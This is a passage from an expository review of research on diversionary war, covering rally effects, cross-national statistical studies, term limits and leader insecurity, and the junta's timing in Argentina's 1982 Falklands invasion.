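Murray describes an argument by the political scientist Michael Colaresi that the public is less likely to rally when it has reason to think the leader created a crisis for personal benefit. Falling popularity, a scandal or an approaching election would all be reasons for suspicion, and these are the same conditions that are supposed to make diversion attractive.

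On the other hand, an unpopular leader has more people to win over. Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose from 72% to 84% after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, while George W. Bush's rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks of the September 11 attacks. Unpopularity could therefore make a large rally possible while making the public less willing to believe that force is necessary.

Approval from abroad may ease suspicion that a leader is using force to stay in office. American presidents have had rallies 8 or 9 points larger when the United Nations Security Council supported the American position than when it did not. This may be because the Council has no interest in getting the president re-elected, so its support suggests a better reason to fight. The comparison doesn't prove that Council support caused the larger rallies, since the Council is also more likely to support a popular cause.

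Survey experiments have given mixed results. Experiments in Japan and Israel suggested that a leader may fail to divert public attention from a prominent scandal. In an American experiment, participants learned of a successful drone strike at a time of economic decline, and their approval of the president rose significantly. A successful strike may therefore raise a president's support even when the economy is bad, but the president has to order it without knowing whether it will succeed.

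### Large rallies in Russia

Russia provides some of the best evidence that a leader can gain support by starting a conflict. President Vladimir Putin's approval rating rose by about 10 points, to 71.6%, after he announced the annexation of Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. It rose again from 69% in January 2022 to 83% in March, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia chose to use force in both cases, and the gains were much larger than the American averages.

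The gains also lasted longer than most American rallies. The Levada Center, a Russian non-governmental pollster, found approval of about 85% at the beginning of 2023, the highest in nearly eight years, so it must have been about that high in 2015, a year after Crimea. But approval had fallen to 60% by July 2020.

The seizure of Crimea was quick and involved little fighting, so Russians saw a gain with few immediate losses. The Russian government also controlled the main television channels. If rallies depend on an absence of criticism, they should be larger and last longer when a government can silence its critics.

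People may be afraid to tell a pollster that they disapprove of their leader, which is a problem in other authoritarian countries too. In a 2020 poll in China, 94% of people appeared to approve of Xi Jinping, but correcting for false answers lowered the estimate to somewhere above 73%.

A rally can be real even if some people lie to pollsters. If 10% of Russians had falsely said that they approved of Putin both before and after the annexation, his rating would have been too high both times, but the rise would still have been real. The rise is misleading only if more people began to lie or if critics became less willing to answer. This is a particular concern with the 2022 figures, because in March of that year Russia made it a crime to spread what the authorities considered false information about the army.

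The same invasion raised President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's approval in Ukraine even more, from 30% to 90%. Attacking a rival may therefore increase the rival leader's popularity more than the attacker's.

### Gaining support by ending a conflict

Leaders can also gain support when a conflict ends. Between 1953 and 2016, American presidents' approval rose by an average of 3 points when an international crisis ended. That is close to the 3.5 points that Baker and Oneal found for disputes beginning in favourable conditions.

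Ending a crisis may show the public that the president is good at foreign policy, as a military victory does in the model by Richards and colleagues. If so, a president who needs to show competence could try to settle a crisis instead of using force.

This option requires an existing crisis. A cynical president could start one in order to settle it, hoping to gain support both times, but the other side might not cooperate. The 3-point average also doesn't show how voters would react to a settlement that looked like a defeat.

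### Leaders who believe in the rally anyway

Murray concludes that presidents have little incentive to create crises for political gain. Small conflicts bring small, unreliable increases in public support, while a major war may bring a large increase at first but can later seriously damage the president politically.

Leaders may not know or believe this. The rallies they remember are likely to be the large ones, and many scholars once made the same mistake. In 1967 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that an international crisis initially makes a president more popular, without adding that the president must handle it well. Even a leader who knows the averages may expect to do better by choosing a weak opponent and a popular cause.

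There are also reasons to think few leaders make this mistake. Modern presidents have their own pollsters, and their advisers know that Carter and the elder Bush lost reelection after two of the largest rallies on record. Leaders who expect voters to be suspicious may avoid using force when they are in trouble, even if they would otherwise have used it.

A leader who wrongly expected a rally could still have started a war to get one. This possibility makes the theory harder to refute, because weak rallies would no longer count against it. The explanation therefore needs evidence that the leader or their advisers expected a rally.

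## Statistical comparisons across countries

If leaders use conflict as a diversion, countries should start more disputes when their leaders are in trouble at home. Researchers have tested this by comparing many countries over many years. In most of these studies, each observation is one country's behaviour towards another in one year, so France's behaviour towards Italy in 1970 and Italy's towards France that year are separate observations. The researchers record whether the first country started a militarized interstate dispute with the second, and how much unrest or economic trouble the first country had. They then use a statistical model to estimate the effect of trouble at home on the chance of a dispute, holding constant other factors such as distance and relative military strength.

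### Democracies and autocracies

A government facing protests can make concessions or send in the police instead of starting a foreign quarrel. Gelpi (1997), in *Democratic Diversions*, argued that earlier studies had failed to find diversion because they ignored these alternatives. Gelpi expected autocrats to repress unrest, which would make them less likely to use force abroad, and democratic leaders to use force abroad to divert attention from it. Data on which challengers used force in 180 international crises between 1948 and 1982 strongly supported both predictions.

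Leeds and Davis (1997), in *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes*, reached a very different conclusion about democracies. They studied 18 rich democracies from 1952 to 1988 and found no consistent link between aggressive behaviour abroad and either a declining economy or the timing of elections. However, other countries made fewer demands on leaders who were politically vulnerable. Leeds and Davis concluded that leaders have the fewest opportunities for a confrontation when they might most want one.

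Both studies could be right. Gelpi studied countries already in a crisis and asked which used force, while Leeds and Davis also looked at ordinary years. If other countries are careful around a troubled democracy, it will have fewer crises but could still be more likely to use force in those it has. The studies also measured different kinds of trouble, since Gelpi looked at unrest and Leeds and Davis at the economy and elections. A mild recession in a rich democracy may not worry its leader nearly as much as riots would.

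Studies of economic growth disagree as well. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder 2013) says in its literature review that Ross Miller found in 1999 that countries with slower growth used more force in their disputes, but that the relationship was statistically significant only for less democratic countries. John Oneal and Jaroslav Tir found almost the reverse in 2006, using data from 1921 to 2001. Economic conditions affected whether democracies started fatal disputes, but made no difference to autocracies. The two studies again measured different outcomes, since Miller looked at how far a dispute escalated and Oneal and Tir looked at whether a fatal one began.

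Oneal and Tir asked whether diversion threatens the democratic peace. They concluded that economic trouble would rarely lead one democracy into war with another, because the economy would have to do very badly first.

Kisangani and Pickering's *The Dividends of Diversion* (2009) covers 140 countries from 1950 to 1996, more than most of this research. They counted foreign military interventions instead of disputes, and estimated how interventions, unrest and economic performance affected one another over time. Mature democracies were more likely than non-democracies to use force as a diversion, and their leaders were more likely to benefit from it. The pattern varied among types of presidential and parliamentary government.

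The finding that leaders benefit is hard to reconcile with Seo and Horiuchi's surveys, in which disputes reduced support for the leader on average. The results may differ because Kisangani and Pickering measured benefits by changes in unrest and the economy, which can improve without the leader becoming more popular. Governments also choose their interventions, whereas a dispute can begin with an incident that neither side planned.

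Kisangani and Pickering counted four research teams that had found democracies divert more than autocracies, three that had found the opposite, and one that had found no difference. Counting studies is a poor way to settle the question, because some had better data than others and several drew on the same records. But if one type of government were much more prone to diversion, researchers would probably have agreed on which one.

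### The choice of target

Leaders may need a suitable opponent to divert attention from trouble at home. A government that suddenly threatened a friendly country would have trouble explaining why. Mitchell and Prins (2004), in *Rivalry and Diversionary Uses of Force*, therefore expected diversion mainly between enduring rivals, which have plenty of existing quarrels to revive. They measured domestic trouble by inflation. High inflation made a country more likely to start a dispute with a rival and less likely to start one with a non-rival.

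A study that combined these two groups might find no effect of inflation, because the increase among rivals would offset the decrease among non-rivals. Mitchell and Prins also found that democratic leaders had the strongest motive to divert but fewer opportunities, which fits their argument about strategic avoidance.

An unresolved claim to territory can also provide an opportunity. Mitchell and Thyne, in *Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior*, studied countries with competing claims to land, waters or rivers, and asked when those claims led to threats or force. Trouble at home had a stronger effect when the claim was more important, for instance because the area contained oil or a sacred site. This fits the idea that a leader needs an issue the public cares about. In *Territorial Diversion*, Tir (2010) found only weak support for the idea that poor economic performance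 makes countries start territorial conflicts.

Haynes expected leaders seeking a rally to choose a familiar enemy and leaders gambling for resurrection to choose a strong one, and tested both predictions using counts of riots, strikes and demonstrations. Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* reports that countries with more unrest tended to start conflicts with more powerful states. They were not more likely to choose rivals, and if anything avoided them. They also did not prefer nearby countries or countries with opposing interests.

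Crisher and Souva (2016), in *Diversion for All?*, found a similar pattern between 1946 and 2000. Trouble at home made weak states more likely to attack strong ones, but had little effect on whether strong states attacked weak ones. This counts against the popular idea that great powers with trouble at home pick fights with small countries.

A preference for strong opponents supports the gambling theory, but it has other possible explanations. A weak state usually has good reasons not to attack a strong one, so its leader's private motives may matter more. A strong state may get concessions from a weak one just by asking, in which case no dispute would appear in the data. A strong state may also exploit a weaker neighbour's unrest, for example by supporting rebels there, and provoke the weaker government into a threat. Only the first explanation involves a leader who chooses to fight for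 personal reasons.

Haynes's result about rivals also conflicts with Mitchell and Prins's. The two studies measured trouble differently, which may matter because inflation affects almost everyone, while a riot may involve only one city or group. Nobody can yet predict with much confidence what kind of opponent a troubled leader will choose.

### Why the studies disagree

Disputes are rare, so a small number of cases can change the result. Zeigler and colleagues had 7,381 observations, but countries started disputes in only about 1% of them, or roughly 70 cases. If the true risk of a dispute were 1% in a quiet year and 1.25% in a troubled one, a researcher with 2,000 observations of each kind would expect 20 disputes in quiet years and 25 in troubled years. But a gap of at least five would appear nearly half the time even if trouble made no difference, so a real increase of one-quarter would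 be very hard to detect.

Small samples also make it easier for researchers to find what they expect. Researchers have to choose which countries to include, how to measure domestic trouble and which disputes to count, and each choice can move a few important cases from one group to another. A surprising or positive result may then be easier to publish than another null result.

Conflict can also cause trouble at home, so many researchers compare this year's disputes with last year's trouble to make sure the trouble came first. This helps, but a quarrel that has been building for several years could still have caused last year's trouble. Kisangani and Pickering address the problem more directly by using each variable's history to separate its effect on the others from their effects on it. Their results still depend on whether those histories affect today's conflict only in the ways the model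 assumes.

Another difficulty is that trouble at home can take many forms. Zeigler and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Brock Blomberg and Gregory Hess in which recessions made external conflict substantially more likely, but only in countries that also had an internal conflict. In *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis*, Zhang (2024) tested the older idea that moderate trouble encourages conflict and severe trouble discourages it. The data covered competing claims to land, waters and rivers from 1962 to 2001, mostly in the Americas and Western Europe. Countries started a dispute in about 6% of the observations.

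Zhang counted eight kinds of unrest, from demonstrations and strikes to assassinations and revolutions. Zhang found no effect on the chance of a dispute when assuming a straight-line relationship. In a model that allowed a curve, the chance rose by about half as the number of events in a year went from 0 to 30. It peaked at around 40 events, and by 80 it was lower than in a country with no unrest.

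Zhang then separated unrest among ordinary people from unrest among the political elite. Strikes, riots and demonstrations had no clear effect, and neither did guerrilla wars, assassinations and revolutions, but government crises and purges did. Going from none of these elite events to seven raised the chance of starting a dispute by about 40%. This makes sense if leaders worry most about the people in a position to replace them.

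The evidence is fragile. Both results barely pass a one-sided test, which counts evidence only in the direction the researcher predicted, and they would fail the stricter two-sided test that most researchers use. Purges are also an ambiguous measure of a leader's weakness. A leader who is jailing rivals may be in danger, but may also have just defeated them and feel free to act abroad.

Studies also differ in which conflicts they count. If trouble at home increases threats but reduces serious fighting, a study of all militarized disputes and a study of deadly ones will reach opposite conclusions.

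Finally, the leader's opponents may avoid a fight. Leeds and Davis found that vulnerable leaders faced fewer demands, which is among the best evidence of strategic avoidance. But recessions often affect many rich countries at once, so foreign governments may instead have made fewer demands because they were busy with their own economies.

Studies of American rivals avoid some of the problems of comparing very different countries. In *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* (2005), Fordham found qualified support for the idea that these rivals try to avoid conflict when an American president has a motive to use force as a diversion. Arena and Bak found no such support in their data on American rivals, so the disagreement must come from how the two studies measured the motive and the rivals' behaviour, or from the years they covered.

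### Term limits

Researchers cannot randomly assign which leaders are at risk of losing office. Term limits offer a partial substitute, because they determine whether a leader can run for re-election. A president in a final term has no personal electoral reason to start a diversionary conflict, but also has less reason to fear voters if a war goes badly.

Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014), in *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability*, collected data on term limits in 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 and found that the democratic peace depends on leaders being able to run again. In *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (2015), they used the same data to estimate the chance that a pair of countries would have a dispute in a given year. It was 0.16% for two democracies without term limits, 0.53% for two democracies with at least one leader in a final term,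 and 0.57% for two autocracies.

When at least one of the two democracies had a leader in the first of two permitted terms, the chance of a dispute was only 0.24%. These countries have the same rules in both terms, so a general difference between countries with and without term limits cannot easily explain why disputes are more likely in the second term.

Conconi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which voters restrain leaders by removing those who start costly conflicts. The threat of removal works only on leaders who could otherwise stay in office. If one country's leader is in a final term and has little to lose, the other country's leader may have to fight even if voters in both countries want peace.

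On average, elections seem to discourage leaders from starting conflicts more than they encourage them to. This counts against any theory in which the wish to be re-elected is a major cause of war. But elections could still encourage diversionary conflict in bad times if they restrain leaders the rest of the time.

Zeigler and colleagues tested this possibility in 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000. They asked whether recessions affect leaders who can run again differently from leaders who cannot. If recessions cause conflict by threatening a leader's re-election, they should have no effect on conflict in a leader's final term.

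That is roughly what they found. For leaders who could run again, a recession raised the yearly chance of starting a dispute with a given country by about 0.4 percentage points. For leaders in a final term, the estimated effect was slightly below zero. The table uses their estimates to compare the chance of starting a dispute in the four situations, with the chance set at 1 for a leader who can run again and whose country is not in a recession.

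| | No recession | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Leader can run again | 1 | 2.1 |
| Leader is in a final term | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The top row supports diversionary theory, since a recession doubles the risk. But leaders in a final term have a higher risk than leaders who can run again, even during a recession. So although the wish to be re-elected may make leaders more aggressive when the economy is weak, removing it would not make them more peaceful. In good times that wish restrains leaders, and without it the risk more than triples.

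The top row also fits a different explanation. Leaders who can run again may usually avoid conflict because they don't want to risk a job they expect to keep. A recession makes them more likely to lose the job anyway, so they have less to protect. This would produce more disputes even if leaders expected no rally and never tried to distract anyone.

The estimates in the table are imprecise. For leaders who could run again, the increase during a recession could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.9 percentage points. For leaders in a final term, the effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 0.8 points to an increase of 0.8 points. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but only narrowly. Zeigler and colleagues define a recession as a year in which output is below its long-term trend, which includes many mild slowdowns that few voters would call a recession.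 They report that the result holds when they count only years in which the economy shrank.

Term limits also don't create a real experiment. Where presidents can serve two terms, those in their second have won re-election, so they are likely to be more popular or more skilful than the average first-term president. They are also older and more experienced. Other countries may treat them differently too. Conconi and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Haynes in which countries were more likely to resist threats from presidents who could not run again. Some final-term disputes may therefore happen because other countries no longer concede quickly to a president's demands.

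A final term also doesn't remove every political motive. The president may still need support in the legislature, want the party to win the next election or hope to change the constitution and stay in office. Zeigler and colleagues describe a rival theory in which constant polling puts leaders under the same public pressure throughout their time in office. That theory alone would predict no difference between first and final terms, but there is a difference in both sets of data.

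Zeigler and colleagues cite Kurt Gaubatz's 1991 finding that democracies are more likely to get into disputes early in the election cycle than late. A leader who wanted a short rally in approval would start disputes late in the cycle, since a gain made just after an election would be gone before the next one.

### One conflict in detail

Researchers can also get around the problem of rare events by studying changes within an ongoing conflict. Ayers, Blair and colleagues do this in *Diversionary Escalation*, which uses 1.8 million incidents that international monitors recorded in eastern Ukraine between 2015 and 2022. Russia supported armed separatists there throughout the period. The study finds that the Russian government used separatist violence to distract from unrest and opposition protests at home.

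The research takes this approach because escalating an existing conflict is easier for a leader than starting a new one, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. The separatists could increase their attacks for a few days and then stop, and the Russian government could deny having given any orders. A leader with this option has little need to invade a new country as a distraction.

This is some of the strongest evidence for diversion by an autocracy. The study compares the same government and the same conflict at different times, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain the result. Because it includes a large number of incidents, it can also detect changes that a yearly count of disputes would miss. But something else could have caused both the protests and the violence, such as a political crisis that angered the Russian opposition and raised tensions with Ukraine.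 The study also covers only one government, which already had a proxy force fighting in a neighbouring country.

A discontented public elsewhere may not want this kind of distraction. Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, found no evidence that discontent over the coronavirus or a slowing economy changed what Chinese survey participants wanted from foreign policy.

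### How large the effect could be

The risk of a dispute with any one opponent is so low that it remains small even when it doubles in a recession. If a country has ten plausible opponents, an increase of 0.4 percentage points a year for each means one extra dispute for every 25 years of recession. Many of those disputes would never get beyond a threat or a show of force.

The effect could be larger where countries already have a dispute. In Zhang's data on competing claims, the average risk is 6% a year, so raising it by half would add about three percentage points. This is one reason to pay more attention to a troubled government with an active territorial dispute than to one that would have to invent a reason to fight.

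The statistics provide much less evidence about major wars, which are too rare for most studies to analyse separately. Results based mainly on threats and minor clashes may not apply to a decision to start a major war, which could destroy the government that makes it. The best-supported conclusion is that trouble at home sometimes makes the use of low-level force somewhat more likely, depending on the type of trouble, the available opponents and whether the leader has an election to win.

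A small average effect could still hide a strong effect on a few leaders. Most leaders who govern during a recession or a wave of strikes are not about to lose office, and researchers cannot identify the few who are from national data on growth and unrest.

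## How leaders lose office and whether they gamble to keep it

Some researchers study individual leaders instead of countries. Scholars had theories about leaders long before they had systematic data on them. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) presents a dataset meant to fill that gap. Archigos records when and how each leader entered and left office, and what happened to the leader afterwards. The 2009 version covers more than 3,000 leaders from 1875 to 2004, and a later version extends to 2014 (*Belén González contributed to new Archigos 4.0 dataset*, 2015).

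A regular exit from office follows the country's rules or customs, as when a prime minister loses an election or a president finishes a term. An irregular exit breaks them, usually through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. A leader overthrown by the army may face exile, prison or death, dangers that a leader who loses an election usually avoids.

These records show what happened to leaders but not what they expected. A leader who spent years fearing a coup that never came is recorded as having left office peacefully. Researchers therefore have to use what happened to other leaders in similar circumstances to estimate how much danger a leader was in.

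### Leaders in danger start fewer crises

Chiozza and Goemans, two of the dataset's three creators, had already tested diversionary theory on an earlier list of leaders. Their 2003 paper, *Peace through Insecurity*, covers 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Each observation is one leader in one year, so the United States has two for 1953, one for Harry Truman and one for Dwight Eisenhower. The crisis it started with Guatemala that year counts only for Eisenhower.

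A leader's risk of losing office may be a cause of crises, a result of them, or both. To separate the two, Chiozza and Goemans first estimate each leader's risk of losing office and propensity to start a crisis from background facts such as the type of government, economic growth and the leader's age. They then test whether the estimated risk predicts crises and whether the estimated propensity predicts loss of office. Because they use the estimated risk instead of what actually happened to the leader that year, they should not mistake a crisis that brought down a secure leader for one that an insecure leader started.

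This works only if some facts affect job security without directly affecting whether a leader starts a crisis, and others do the reverse. Chiozza and Goemans assume that a leader's age, and how long leaders usually last in that country, affect job security but give the leader no direct reason to start a crisis. They also assume that the number of bordering countries, and the time since the leader last started a crisis, affect whether the leader starts one but don't directly affect job security.

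Secure leaders were about three times as likely as insecure ones to start a crisis, the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts. In a democracy, a leader with a low risk of losing office had a 2.8% chance of starting a crisis in a given year, compared with 0.9% for a leader with a high risk. In an autocracy, the figures were 2.4% and 0.8%. The model estimates a single effect of insecurity for all governments, so the similar ratios don't show that democratic and autocratic leaders react to insecurity in the same way.

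The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson offered a reason for this pattern in 1995. A secure leader is more likely to stay in office after a defeat, and so has less to lose by risking one. The same reasoning could explain why democratic leaders started crises about half as often as autocrats. The difference disappeared once Chiozza and Goemans accounted for democratic leaders' greater risk of losing office. This fits the evidence on term limits from Conconi and colleagues.

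It may also explain some of the weak results on the economy. Economic growth, which Chiozza and Goemans measured by energy use per person, made leaders more secure and therefore more likely to start crises. Among equally secure leaders, however, growth seemed to make crises less likely, though the evidence for this was weaker. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at growth and crises would have found no link between them.

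Their estimates of what happens to leaders after a crisis are harder to reconcile with the caution of insecure leaders.

| Chance of losing office in a year | At peace | After a victory | After a draw | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic leader | 16.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Autocrat | 6.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% |

On these figures, a leader in trouble has much to gain from a crisis and almost nothing to lose. But the figures probably understate the danger of defeat, because a defeat counts against whoever is in office when the war ends, even if rivals removed the previous leader in an early year of the war. Leaders also seemed to be at greater risk when a crisis was likely but had not begun. Among democratic leaders at peace, the yearly risk of losing office was 9% where conditions made a crisis unlikely and 34% where they made one likely, which is the opposite of a rally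 effect.

The main estimate also has a weakness. Chiozza and Goemans estimate a leader's risk of losing office partly from victories, draws and defeats. If a leader starts a crisis and wins it within the same year, the victory lowers the leader's estimated risk for that year, so it looks as if a secure leader started the crisis. When they allowed for this by including the outcomes in both parts of the model, the coefficient for insecurity halved, from −0.330 to −0.165, but remained statistically significant. With everything else the same, a coefficient of that size would make secure leaders a little under twice as likely as insecure ones to start a crisis, rather than three times as likely.

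The assumptions about age and usual time in office are also open to doubt. An old leader may be in more of a hurry. Chiozza and Goemans acknowledge that usual time in office may reflect a country's institutions and society, which could affect foreign policy in other ways. Even so, only a large error would turn their result into support for the idea that leaders generally start crises because their jobs are at risk.

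### Elections and coups

The 2003 study does not distinguish between a prime minister who loses an election and a dictator whom soldiers shoot. Chiozza and Goemans separated the two in their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, where they argue that leaders' decisions depend on how they expect to leave office. As in the earlier worked example, a leader who expects to leave in the ordinary way could lose a safe retirement by losing a war, but defeat adds little danger for one who already expects a coup or a revolt.

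A war can help such a leader without making them popular. The leader can use it to send disloyal troops away from the capital, or to destroy a camp across the border where exiled opponents are preparing to return.

Chiozza and Goemans test the argument with a competing-risks model, which estimates a separate rate of exit for each way of leaving office. One leader might have a 15% chance of losing an election this year and a 1% chance of falling to a coup, while for another these chances are reversed. The 2003 study would treat these two leaders as equally insecure. The later competing-risks analysis linked conflict to the risk of forcible removal, but did not find that the risk of ordinary removal encouraged leaders to fight.

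This is compatible with the earlier result. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that secure leaders start crises in 1% of years. Four-fifths of insecure leaders face ordinary removal and start crises in 0.5% of years, while the other fifth face violent removal and start them in 2%. Insecure leaders as a group then start crises in 0.8% of years, so insecurity appears to make leaders more peaceful, even though those facing violent removal are twice as likely to start a crisis as secure leaders.

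The theory is about leaders' fear for their own fate, but researchers have to infer that fear from conditions that usually go with it, such as civil war or a history of coups. Those conditions can also cause conflict in other ways. For example, a neighbour that arms rebels makes a violent overthrow more likely, but it also gives the government a reason to attack regardless of what the leader expects to happen to them. Private records of leaders discussing their own fate when they decided to fight would be stronger evidence, but few leaders leave them.

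Violent removals are also more common in countries with weak institutions. The historical part of the 2011 book covers Central America from 1848 to 1918, where states were small and coups were common. A president there who feared a coup could attack a neighbour of similar strength and might survive a defeat by fleeing abroad. Attacking a great power is a much worse gamble, because the retaliation could destroy the government and kill a leader who would otherwise have lived in exile.

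### Fighting on in a losing war

Starting a war and prolonging one are different decisions, because a leader who is already losing has fewer alternatives than a leader at peace. Chiozza and Goemans deliberately excluded decisions to continue fighting from their 2003 study. Its results therefore do not count against Downs and Rocke's original version of gambling for resurrection, which is about leaders already at war.

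The best evidence for that version comes from what happens to leaders after they lose a war. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared the fates of defeated leaders in democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which combine features of both. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also suffer exile, imprisonment or death whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous.

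A leader who expects to survive a moderate defeat, or to retire safely after it, has a reason to settle before the defeat becomes a disaster. The leader of a mixed regime has no such reason, so even a small chance of victory is worth fighting for. Goemans found that wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

In *War and punishment*, also published in 2000, Goemans applied the argument to Germany, Russia, France and Britain in the First World War. The book starts from the idea that two sides fight until they know enough about each other's strengths and weaknesses to agree on terms. A government that discovers it is weaker than it thought should therefore ask for less, but German leaders asked for more. They had no coherent list of aims when the war began, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)*,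 and their aims widened in the second half of the war as victory became less likely.

Goemans's explanation is that German leaders expected punishment even after a modest defeat. Germany was a mixed regime in which parliament was elected but the emperor and army kept much of the power. Its leaders needed gains from the war to compensate the public for its sacrifices, as in Goemans and Fey's account. Those sacrifices grew with each year of fighting, so the leaders needed a more favorable settlement while their chance of winning it fell.

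1914-1918-online instead attributes Germany's wider aims to a shift of power towards the Supreme Command, the leadership of the army. The emperor, the government and parliament were all competing for control, and even the moderates did not rule out taking territory. If this is right, Germany's aims grew because different people were setting them, not because the same people became more desperate. Early victories had also encouraged ambitious demands in 1914, so bad news cannot have been the only cause.

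Germany's leaders also disagreed about which risks to take. 1914-1918-online's *Peace Initiatives* describes how military and naval leaders pressed for unrestricted submarine warfare to break the stalemate. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared that it would bring the United States into the war and tried a peace initiative. He and the military leaders served the same regime and faced the same threat of revolution, so that threat alone does not explain who wanted to take the risk.

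Defeat brought down the German monarchy and sent the emperor, Wilhelm II, into exile. But Paul von Hindenburg, who had led the Supreme Command since 1916, went unpunished and won the presidency in 1925. He could not have known during the war how he would fare, but his case shows that the type of government can be a poor guide to what will happen to a particular person.

Leaders may also be able to end a losing war without taking all the blame. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) argue that a leader can replace the foreign minister and then concede defeat with less political damage. They found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when governments replaced their foreign ministers. They did not test whether those leaders then escaped punishment. The finding might also reflect leaders who had already decided to make peace and appointed a new minister to negotiate it.

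Evidence from civil wars supports the idea that the prospect of punishment prolongs fighting. Prorok studied government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Leaders responsible for the war were more likely than others to be punished if it went badly. They were also less likely to end the war or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to have an extreme outcome. This is close to a direct test because it links leaders' risk of punishment to their refusal to settle. It also suggests that a new leader can sometimes end a war that the old one would have been punished for losing.

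### Safe retirement, prosecution and purges

The evidence suggests that a leader who can still win re-election, and would retire safely after losing, will be more cautious than usual as the risk of losing office rises. For presidents in a final term, the evidence on term limits is a better guide than the 2003 study, because Chiozza and Goemans do not count American presidents who leave after two terms as having been removed. Once a war is going badly, even a leader who expects a comfortable retirement may delay admitting defeat, but has less reason to risk a disaster than one who expects prison.

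The effect of prosecution is harder to assess. A leader who expects to go to prison after leaving office has a strong reason to stay, as does a dictator facing a coup. But a court case takes time, the leader may win it, and a successor may offer a pardon. A war helps only if it would keep the leader in office or make prosecution less likely. If the constitution sets a firm date for leaving, even a victory may do neither, and an illegal or disastrous war could lead to more charges. The research on forcible removal is therefore only weak evidence that a leader facing prosecution would start a war.

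A leader who expects a violent purge or a coup should have a stronger motive to gamble on conflict if victory would weaken the people behind the threat. A quick success might silence rivals in the ruling party, but a war against a serious opponent gives generals more troops and prestige, which is dangerous if the generals are the ones plotting.

Great powers offer few cases for testing these predictions because their leaders seldom lose office by force. Chiozza and Goemans found that major powers were more likely than other countries to start crises even when their leaders were equally secure, so much of great powers' behavior must have causes other than insecurity. The average leader in their study had about a 1% chance of starting a crisis in a given year. If fear of a purge tripled that, the chance would still be only about 3%.

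## Case histories of wars called diversionary

Statistical studies can show whether insecure leaders fight more often, but seldom why a particular leader went to war. Historians can read what leaders said in private, find out when planning began and check whether events abroad explain the timing. If a government decided on war before its troubles at home began, those troubles did not cause the decision. Diversion is much more likely if leaders took up an old plan just after a wave of riots and nothing abroad had changed.

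Fravel looked for evidence of diversion in Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, two wars that the theory should explain easily. If it fails in these cases, it will probably fail in harder ones. Fravel found surprisingly little support for it in either war.

### The case for diversion in the Falklands

Argentina claims the Falklands, which it calls the Malvinas, and has resented British rule there since Britain expelled Argentine settlers in 1833. From 1976 a junta of the heads of the army, navy and air force ruled Argentina. By early 1982 the country was in recession, with inflation above 100% a year. On 30 March demonstrators in Buenos Aires protested violently against the government's economic policies. Argentine troops landed on the Falklands three days later. *Malvinas Conflict as a Distracting Mechanism of Internal Problems in Argentina*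 concludes that the junta invaded to distract the public and that this worked briefly.

The junta was also divided. The armed services were traditional rivals, and General Leopoldo Galtieri had become president only in December 1981. The British ambassador reported at the time that the navy had played a decisive part in the change of government.

In a 1992 chapter, Levy and Lily Vakili treated the invasion as diversionary. E-International Relations' *The Falklands War* quotes their definition of diversion, which is as broad as the one Levy used elsewhere, so it covers a general who fights to keep the support of other officers as well as one who fights to please the public.

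### When the junta decided

After the war, the junta's members and their planners testified in secret and under oath to an Argentine government inquiry. The government declassified the testimony in 2012. In *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (2019), Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino used it to argue that the junta had settled on using force well before the protests.

Planning began before Galtieri took office. According to *The Year of the Malvinas*, the navy's commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, told Vice-Admiral Juan Lombardo on 15 December to prepare a plan to "take them but not necessarily to keep them". Schenoni and colleagues date the junta's formal decision to 5 January. A later directive called for using military power to make Britain accept Argentine control.

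The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), the report of the official British inquiry, concludes that the junta probably did not order the invasion until much later, on 31 March or 1 April. It attributes the invasion mainly to a confrontation on the island of South Georgia and partly to the demonstrations.

These accounts can be reconciled. The order of events suggests that the government decided in January to prepare an invasion but was still free to cancel it in March.

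| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 1981 | Anaya orders a plan to occupy the islands |
| 22 December | Galtieri becomes president |
| 5 January 1982 | The junta formally decides to prepare to use force |
| 26–27 February | Britain and Argentina hold talks in New York |
| 19 March | British scientists find an Argentine party on South Georgia |
| 24 March | Planners set a date for the landing |
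| 28 March | The Argentine fleet sails south with marines on board |
| 30 March | Demonstrators protest in Buenos Aires |
| 2 April | Argentine troops land on the Falklands |

The fleet sailed two days before the protest on 30 March, so the protest can at most have made the junta less willing to call the ships back.

Both sets of witnesses had reasons to prefer their own dates. Argentine officers would not have wanted to admit that they had sent conscripts to die for the government's popularity. British ministers were easier to excuse for failing to foresee the invasion if Argentina had decided on it late. The sailing date is better evidence because it depends less on anyone's account of their motives.

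### The talks and South Georgia

Events abroad also explain much of the timing. In January 1982 Argentina proposed monthly talks that would lead Britain to recognize its sovereignty over the islands within a year. The 150th anniversary of British rule fell in January 1983. The negotiators in New York agreed on the outline of a commission, but Britain would not promise to give up the islands against the islanders' wishes. On 1 March Argentina's foreign ministry publicly reserved the right to end the talks and choose another procedure.

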